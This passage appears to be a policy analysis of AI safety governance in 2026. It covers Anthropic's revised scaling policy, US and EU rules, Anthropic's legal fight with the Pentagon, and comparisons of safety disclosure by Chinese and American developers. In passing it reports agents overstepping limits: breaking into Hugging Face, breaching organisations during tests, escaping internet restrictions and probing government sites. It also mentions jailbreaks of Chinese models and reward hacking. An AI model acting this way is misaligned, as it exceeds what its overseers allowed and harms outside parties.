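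Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on its rivals. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
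| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's document, but it follows from the other three. It describes a close race with a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic could go ahead in that case, though it would still have to publish a risk report and explain why it thought the benefits justified the risks.

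The second promise resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms hold back because each would respond if the other sped up. This would work only if rivals made a similar promise and could check on each other. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

Some of the rest of the policy is stricter than before. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review some of these reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, although GovAI's first reaction to the update was "rather negative". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but says withdrawing them openly is better than breaking them silently.

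Anthropic says it withdrew its pledge to pause before the situation it feared had arisen, in which competition would force it to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge. The pledge was therefore never tested. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. This fits the argument for central control quite well, because Anthropic was saying it would accept a rule that bound everyone but not one that bound only itself.

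### Pauses in the summer of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work later that year, mostly after something had gone wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement-learning training it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

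OpenAI paused some work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on internet access, and that OpenAI would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

No law required these pauses, so they count as voluntary practice. But breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits and criminal investigations, so some of the caution may have been legal self-protection. The August pause was also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

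The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to what a safety framework is supposed to achieve, because it followed from a test result rather than an accident outside the company. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. The summer's incidents had probably made managers more willing to listen to the testers.

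In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could provide some of the evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises depend on, because they would see models and safeguards that rivals can't. For this to work, both companies would have to let the evaluators share their findings, at least with the evaluators at the other company.

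### How California and Europe turn promises into duties

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They can't punish employees who report serious dangers.

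The law lets developers choose their own thresholds. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so public embarrassment probably matters more.

A duty to keep published promises can also discourage ambitious ones, because a developer can be fined for breaking a strict rule but risks very little by publishing a vague one. Anthropic handles this by describing its legal compliance in separate documents. Its voluntary policy can then go further than the law, but California may be unable to fine Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in that policy.

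The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

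The European compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the largest Chinese training runs exceed it. A Chinese developer that offers a model above the threshold in Europe would have duties there that it doesn't have at home. European law might lead companies such as MiniMax to do more severe-risk testing than any pledge organised in Beijing would.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government has preferred agreements to laws, but its requests can be hard to refuse. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It then directs three agencies to build a secret test of models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national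 security* (2026). Developers of such models can choose to give the government early access. The order asks for a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Participation in the executive order's system is voluntary on paper. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) mentions the worry that the system will later become mandatory. By July the government had nonetheless barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

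Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order. Their praise isn't strong evidence of enthusiasm, because the government had just punished one of them. They may still have meant it, since a test run by the National Security Agency could use secret knowledge that companies lack. Senator Mark Warner also welcomed the order, but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

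The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. The state convened it, as with the Chinese pledge of December 2024, and its signatures are weak evidence for the same reason. Anthropic signed four days after losing a court case against the government that organised it.

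### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That case began with a disagreement over how the American military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The military version allowed some uses that the commercial one didn't, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused some of them. Its limits were voluntary safety practice because the law didn't require them.

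According to the California court, Anthropic set the limits because it thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor shut it down. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

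On 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop both limits. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Hegseth also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

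Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the Pentagon could respond to one developer's restraint by buying from another.

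In the model used earlier, officials rewarded care by punishing accidents. Here they punished the safeguard itself, which makes the political term p negative. With a p of −2, the market-based firm in the example would choose one unit of effort instead of three. Anthropic estimated that a full ban could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, but it kept both limits. On the same day it met Hegseth, it had backed down from its pause pledge under pressure from competitors. The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because a pause could make Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers, while keeping the military limits lost it only some customers.

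### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but couldn't use a law against saboteurs to make an example of a critic. Part of her evidence was a 4 March email in which a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

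On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the second law and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California case was decided under a law about the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second law covers "any person". The majority decided that the Pentagon didn't need to show bad intent. It also found that the company's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the exclusion. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

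The September ruling could discourage safeguards well beyond military contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the ruling may let the government act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Steptoe reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. The California order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The order doesn't specify what the researchers asked, but filters against biological weapons might mistakenly block the kind of questions a disease agency asks. If a court counts such refusals as a security risk, developers that sell to the government have a reason to loosen their filters.

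The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

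Until then, Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed only one win to create risks for every contractor that uses Claude.

### The recourse that Anthropic had

Anthropic could resist because it had several forms of recourse. A Chinese developer in a similar dispute would have weaker versions of some of them.

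| Recourse | What Anthropic got from it | A Chinese developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A suspension within a month, then one win and one loss | Can sue agencies, but not over acts of state in fields such as defence |
| Press and public statements | A public case for its limits, which a judge treated as protected speech | Founders avoid criticising regulators, especially since Jack Ma's case |
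| Staff | Support in court from 38 people at major AI companies | Engineers may need official approval to travel |
| Industry bodies | A brief from trade associations | The main AI alliance takes guidance from a ministry |
| Other customers and investors | Revenue that didn't depend on the Pentagon | Similar for firms with large foreign sales |

The courts made the biggest difference. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies challenge government agencies, but it excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party. Alibaba accepted its 2021 fine without suing. Even in the United States, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the government on national security, so a developer can't count on winning.

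A Chinese developer would also struggle to find allies like Anthropic's, who didn't need the Pentagon's permission to take part in its court cases. The 38 AI employees told the California court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. In Washington, retired military officers and the American Civil Liberties Union were among those who offered briefs, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026). TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) backed Anthropic on behalf of companies, some of which could be targeted under the same law.

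Anthropic could wait for the courts because it had money from elsewhere. It listed its shares in New York on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next day, as the shares fell towards their offer price of $83, Michael said on television that the company was still a supply chain risk. Investors had evidently decided that the dispute wouldn't ruin the company. That doesn't show whether they will tolerate a long voluntary pause, which Anthropic would now have to justify to many more shareholders.

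Among Chinese developers, MiniMax comes closest to this kind of independence because most of its revenue comes from abroad. But its founders and engineers live in China, and officials there can delay its next product. Losing a Chinese state contract would hurt the company less than publishing a statement like Anthropic's.

Being able to refuse governments and sue them protects careless developers as well as careful ones. It let Anthropic keep its limits, but it also let Meta refuse the European code of practice. An American company could sue to block a safety rule as readily as Anthropic sued to keep a safeguard. A Chinese developer would find it harder to resist an order either to adopt a safeguard or to drop one, so its safety practice depends more on what officials want.

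## Measured safety practice in China and the United States

Chinese developers seldom publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published result for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available by launch day. The leading American companies publish much more. But this count measures what developers tell the public, and the gap between the two countries is smaller in the evidence on how the models behave.

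### A count of published results

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, which SemiAnalysis published in October 2026, covered models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to the news site Arab48, the researchers listed 741 models made for products and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether anyone could download its parameters. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety findings specific to each model. They counted tests of harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

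A company's general statement that it had tested its models did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in its public account of its training methods that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses, but an outsider can't connect that statement to a particular release.

The definition counts a toxicity score the same as a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, so some of the 31 results may have little to do with severe risks. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express.

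The count is strict in one respect, because a result for a company's main model did not carry over to its other versions. A company that tests its largest model thoroughly and then releases nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%, while a company that releases one model with an identical report would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and divide their models differently.

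The gap between start-ups and large firms depends on whether results are counted per release or per company. The five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun) published results for 20 of 317 releases, or 6.3%, and the four large firms for 11 of 540, or 2.0%. By this measure, the start-ups look three times as open. But the large firms released about 135 models each, compared with about 63 for each start-up. Per company, the start-ups published an average of four results and the large firms 2.75, or about one and a half times as many.

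SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long safety reports with their major models, but American companies also release small and experimental models with much less documentation. If the same rule were applied to everything Google has released since 2021, the figure would probably be well below 100%. Comparing each company's most capable model from each year would be fairer. SemiAnalysis also stressed that developers may have run tests without publishing them.

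### Two indices that include American developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades American and Chinese companies on the same scale. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, and the experts decided how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

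| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
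| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 grade points and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. This difference of about one point is half the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which work under the same government. Mistral, a French company, finished last. Differences between companies in the same country can be larger than any effect state control has on safety practice.

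The gap also varies widely by area. In risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, all three Chinese companies failed, while the American companies averaged about 1.8. In current harms, which includes safety benchmarks and the record of real incidents, the American companies averaged about 1.5 and the Chinese about 1.4. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher in this area than Meta or xAI.

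These grades reflect legal compliance as well as voluntary practice. The institute wrote that the rating of each Chinese company "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Without the credit for compliance, the Chinese grades would be lower still. Some of the American companies' safety work is now required by law too. The experts received a summary of the rules in each place, but the institute did not tell them how to adjust for those rules.

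The evidence also favours companies that answered the institute's survey. Four American developers and Zhipu did, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Several indicators concern institutions that Chinese firms have less reason to join, such as a G7 reporting scheme. The experts had to assume that official company reports were true.

Grades can also change for reasons largely unrelated to a company's conduct. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), noted that Zhipu had begun to share more about how it assessed risks. Half a year later, Zhipu received a failing grade for risk assessment, and its overall grade fell from D to D-. Zhipu may have done less for its newer models, or the experts may have raised their expectations. The panel had also gained a member, which may have affected the grades.

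No American company scored above a C+ in risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran a trial to measure whether its current flagship model helps people cause real harm, and almost none had a fully independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. American developers publish more tests than Chinese developers do, but those tests still leave out important risks.

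In a second index, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information up to the end of 2025 and asked the developers for corrections. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Zhipu's had a published safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents available only in Chinese.

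Five agents are too few to establish much. If Chinese developers published frameworks at the same rate as the others, 56%, a group of five would include at most one agent with a framework about 12% of the time. The index also used a looser definition of a framework, counting Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI as well as Anthropic's policy on severe risks. This explains how Zhipu could pass in the index when the Future of Life Institute found that it had no safety framework.

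For each agent, Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as internal test results and protection against malicious instructions. They found all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code and one for Moonshot's agent. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries were empty, so poor documentation is common outside China too.

### How the models behave

Chinese state testers have found weaknesses in Chinese models, but they rarely name the models. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released safety ratings of 15 models used to write code, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, by the political scientist Jeff Ding. Ding notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results in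 its later research report.

CAICT reported that attacks raised one unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output by 200%, which means the rate tripled. It could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and a customer would react very differently to each. CAICT recruits companies for its tests through the AI Industry Alliance, so it may have to keep them anonymous to get them to participate. But anonymity removes most of the commercial reward for doing well. CAICT planned to issue certificates after its 2026 tests, which would at least give the better-performing companies something to show customers.

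Not all of this testing concerns severe risks. CAICT and the financial company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they labelled a new content security risk. In another set of tests, all 15 models gave made-up information more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT's original benchmark of April 2024 included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. Its update for early 2025 reported only on made-up information, although Ding later found that CAICT had also tested the coding models.

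Concordia AI's risk monitor is closer to what a frontier safety framework calls for. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it tests models from 15 leading developers worldwide for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Because the same organisation tests Chinese and American models, the results don't depend on what each developer chooses to publish.

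In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August its *AI Safety in China* reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the monitor behind the indices in July, so changes in the tests could account for part of the rise. The indices also combine a model's capabilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a more capable model can score worse even if its developer has become more careful. The most useful figure for studying state control would be the strength of safeguards among equally capable models, broken down by developer.

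Chinese models have done poorly in less formal tests. In late 2025, researchers at the China Media Project used simple, well-known jailbreaks to get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max within minutes. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, according to the project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. The researchers tried one family of attacks and didn't report a success rate over many attempts, so their result shows that the safeguards were weak against a known trick, but it doesn't show how the models compare overall. The experts who graded Alibaba for the Future of Life Institute, using standard benchmarks, thought the company had done better than expected.

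### Why disclosure and behaviour can diverge

Safety reports help outsiders judge the danger a model poses, but they don't remove it. Anthropic received the highest grade for information sharing, and it also built Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for many of them. OpenAI has published extensive safety reports, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

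Publishing can also make a careful company look worse than a secretive one. DeepSeek's technical papers report that jailbreaks worked on one of its models up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that skipped or withheld the comparison would have avoided the embarrassment. DeepSeek deserves some credit for disclosing the result, even though it was poor.

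Chinese developers also present their results to the regulators who handle registration. Preparing for the content tests can make a model better at refusing abusive or hateful requests, which many standard benchmarks reward. This could help explain why Zhipu and Alibaba did fairly well in current harms but failed in risk assessment.

A Chinese model may behave well because of an American developer's safety work. Chinese labs learn from American models partly by training on their answers, and a model trained on a cautious chatbot's answers may learn to refuse some of the same requests. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese models' good behaviour comes from this. If the effect is large, benchmark scores overstate how much safety work Chinese developers have done themselves.

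Safety results also depend on which product is tested. DeepSeek says that a separate risk control system compensates for its model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, but people who download the model don't get that system. The China Media Project tested DeepSeek's own website, where the system should have been running, and still bypassed its safeguards. For an open-weight model, separate results for the website and the downloaded version would be much more informative than either alone.

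### Comparing developers within China

Chinese developers share a legal system but differ in their ties to the state. If those ties affected how open developers are about safety, a comparison like this one should show it.

| Developer | Ties to the state | What it has disclosed | Outside measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-supported | A framework with red lines; tests of Chinese and foreign models | Not graded |
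| Zhipu | Municipal investors; public bodies among its customers | Account of a staged release; answers to the institute's survey | 0.88; safety framework by the Agent Index's loose definition |
| DeepSeek | Small state stakes, mostly without votes, since June 2026 | Jailbreak rates; general account of its testing | 0.47 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu | Party organisations; 1% state stakes in some Alibaba and ByteDance subsidiaries | Results for 11 of 540 releases | 0.87 for Alibaba; others not graded |
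| Moonshot | Mostly private investors | Very little about its agent | 1 of 8 kinds of safety information |

Closer ties to the state do not consistently go with more disclosure. The government-supported laboratory has published the most and privately financed Moonshot very little, but the laboratory, unlike the companies, doesn't depend on selling its models. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and has worked with Concordia AI, either of which could have made it more open regardless of who owns its shares. The four large firms all have party organisations, yet they published results for a smaller share of their releases than the start-ups did.

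DeepSeek's score can't be used to judge the effect of the state's investment, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and the national fund became a shareholder that month. The score can serve as a baseline. The next edition could provide a later score for comparison, but the institute kept DeepSeek for only "one additional iteration" because the company no longer had a model among the ten most capable. DeepSeek's V4 appeared too late to affect that decision. If the institute drops DeepSeek, someone else will have to apply the same indicators to it.

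Several Chinese developers took new safety measures within about three months of each other in 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, and Moonshot carried out a review in September. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and described how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in the way its success is scored. Late that month, Concordia AI also reported steps to curb offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi models.

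These measures differ in how much a company gives up and in how strongly they suggest concern about severe risks. Zhipu accepted a delay before anyone could download its model, a real sacrifice for a company that competes by releasing models openly. A new department costs money, but its staff could spend most of their time on registration and content. Reducing reward hacking makes an agent more useful as well as safer, so DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to do it even if nobody cared about severe risks.

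The timing is consistent with developers responding to a signal from the state, since the measures followed Xi Jinping's July speech and that summer's talks on stricter release reviews. Moonshot also had reason to be careful because of the reported investigation into its handling of users' queries. But foreign events, such as the attack on Hugging Face and Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test, could have prompted the same measures. The measures also differed between developers, whereas a single instruction from officials would more likely have made them similar.

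SemiAnalysis counts only published test results, so a department or a restriction on cyber use wouldn't raise a company's percentage. Zhipu's staged release would raise it only if Zhipu published what its evaluations had found. The count therefore misses some of the most important voluntary restraint in both China and the United States.

### Distance from the frontier

The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If this lag explained the whole gap, Chinese developers would publish about as much as American ones did for equally capable models.

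On that estimate, the best Chinese models of September 2026 were about as capable as American models from early March. Anthropic was already testing for dangerous capabilities in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4, a weaker model. Much of the gap in safety practice therefore remains when models are compared at equal ability instead of by release date.

That comparison doesn't rule out a follower's other reason not to test, which is that people can already use a stronger American model. We could tell the two explanations apart if a Chinese developer took the lead, but this could take a long time because much of Chinese progress comes from following American work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from it.

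If Chinese developers match Mythos, their response may partly show whether limited capability or state control explains their silence about severe-risk tests. According to ChinaTalk, one of Zhipu's founders predicted that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026, and an American think tank expected it in February 2027. A developer with such a model could no longer treat the cyber danger as remote, even if American models were still ahead. If developers then published severe-risk tests without being told to, their earlier silence probably had more to do with capability than with state control. If they waited for the regulator to demand tests, state control would be the more likely explanation.

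### Computing power and money

Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Either shortage could explain some of the missing safety tests.

But within China, the start-ups published results for a larger share of their releases than Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which are far richer. The four large companies also published fewer results per company, even after allowing for the number of models. In the United States, xAI received a failing grade despite having plenty of chips. Thorough testing may require resources, but companies that have them don't necessarily use them for testing.

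Sorting the 31 Chinese results by how much compute each test needs would help show whether the chip shortage is the main obstacle. If it were, developers would publish results from question-and-answer tests on biology and cyber skills, which need little compute, and leave out only the tests that need a lot. If they published neither, something else must be discouraging them. The best way to separate the effect of the shortage from that of state control would be to compare two developers with similar ties to the state, only one of which had gained many more chips, and see whether its testing increased.

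### Open weights

Most leading Chinese developers let people download their best models, and a company that gives a model away earns little from it to pay for testing. Losing control of the model after release could also discourage a developer from measuring its dangers, but it could just as well encourage more testing beforehand.

American experience suggests that releasing open-weight models doesn't prevent a company from disclosing its safety practices. Meta, which released the open-weight Llama models, published a safety framework. Many Chinese labs had built their early models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it published tests in which its researchers had trained one to be as dangerous as they could make it. However, both companies had far more money than a Chinese start-up.

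Mistral is a better comparison for the Chinese start-ups. It releases many open-weight models, trails the American leaders and has much less computing power. It has no Communist Party organisation, yet it scored below all three Chinese companies. The comparison is not conclusive, because Mistral is only one company and the French government also promotes it as a national champion. But its record shows that a developer can do very little on safety even without Chinese-style state control.

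SemiAnalysis recorded whether each Chinese model was downloadable, so its data could help separate the effect of openness from that of state control. A researcher could compare the open and closed models of a single company, such as Alibaba, whose ties to the state are the same for both. If Alibaba published results more often for its closed models, openness would explain part of the gap. But a company may keep its most capable models closed, so the models compared would also need to be similar in ability.

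### Foreign customers

Foreign customers don't seem to have made Chinese developers much more open so far, judging by MiniMax's failure to publish its promised framework.

Manus has Chinese founders, but it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and sells its agent worldwide. Its foreign incorporation and customers had not made it more open about safety. In the Agent Index, it tied with Moonshot for the least safety information, with one of eight kinds. Manus builds its agent on other companies' models, so it may feel less responsible for testing them.

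Large business customers may ask harder questions than people who download an app, and European regulators may ask harder questions than either. A useful study would compare a Chinese company's safety documents for a model it sells in Europe with those for a similar model it sells only in China. The company's owners and party organisation would be the same for both models, so any difference would have to come from the market or from European law. Only documents that go beyond what European law requires would count as voluntary practice.

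### Publication habits

Chinese developers have won trust abroad by publishing model parameters and architectures, at some cost to their revenue, as ChinaTalk points out. A company that explains in detail how it built a model could add a few pages on biological tests, so a general reluctance to publish can't explain the gap. A regional habit also seems an unlikely explanation, since the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung have published safety documents.

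Chinese developers may instead have learned to report safety matters to officials, even though they publish their technical work. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that China's frontier AI regulation relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI. In that system, a company can meet every expectation without publishing anything on severe risks. A company may also fear that publishing a weakness would embarrass the officials who registered the model.

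This habit is partly a product of state control, so it isn't a fully separate explanation. Whether control has reduced testing or only publication remains unknown. Finding out would require comparing what companies give regulators in private with what they publish. If the private files contained serious tests of biological and cyber risks, Chinese developers would be doing much more voluntary work than current measurements can detect. CAICT, which has already asked companies about their safety work, is one of the few bodies that could publish such a comparison without naming anyone.

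## Safety records of other state-directed industries

Private safety tests at AI companies are hard to study. Safety in Chinese mining, construction and heavy industry has been easier to study because researchers could check reported figures against other evidence. These industries combined growth targets, state ownership and close ties between managers and officials. Some firms used political connections to avoid safety rules, but annual deaths in Chinese coal mines fell by about 95% between 2002 and 2018, after the central government began to hold officials responsible for them.

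Most of this evidence concerns legally required safety measures. It can still show how firms respond to political protection, punishment and targets, which also affect their reasons for doing voluntary safety work.

### Worker deaths at politically connected firms

Fisman and Wang (2015) studied political connections and worker deaths at about 280 listed Chinese companies in mining, metals, oil, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been at least a vice-mayor in its home city, or a provincial or central official of similar or higher rank. More than 90% of these executives came from city governments.

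| | Connected companies | Unconnected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Worker deaths per 1,000 employees a year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |

The figures on violations cover only companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the study. They come from newspaper searches, because companies didn't have to disclose violations. The difference in years without deaths could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

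Connected companies had death rates two to three times as high as other companies, even after Fisman and Wang adjusted for size, industry, province and state ownership. Connected companies were larger and had more state ownership, which could explain some of the unadjusted gap.

The study's comparison of the same companies over time combines those that gained a connection with those that lost one, so it doesn't show separately whether deaths fell after a connected executive left. The study does show that accidents often ended connections. Among companies with a connected executive, 64% still had one a year later if nobody had died at work, compared with 44.7% after a fatal accident.

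The executives usually did well. In 26 cases, a company lost its political connection in the year after a fatal accident. The connected executives moved to senior jobs at other companies in 19 of these cases, joined semi-governmental agencies in three, and retired in four. The state seldom seems to have ended a negligent manager's career in these cases, though it may have been able to.

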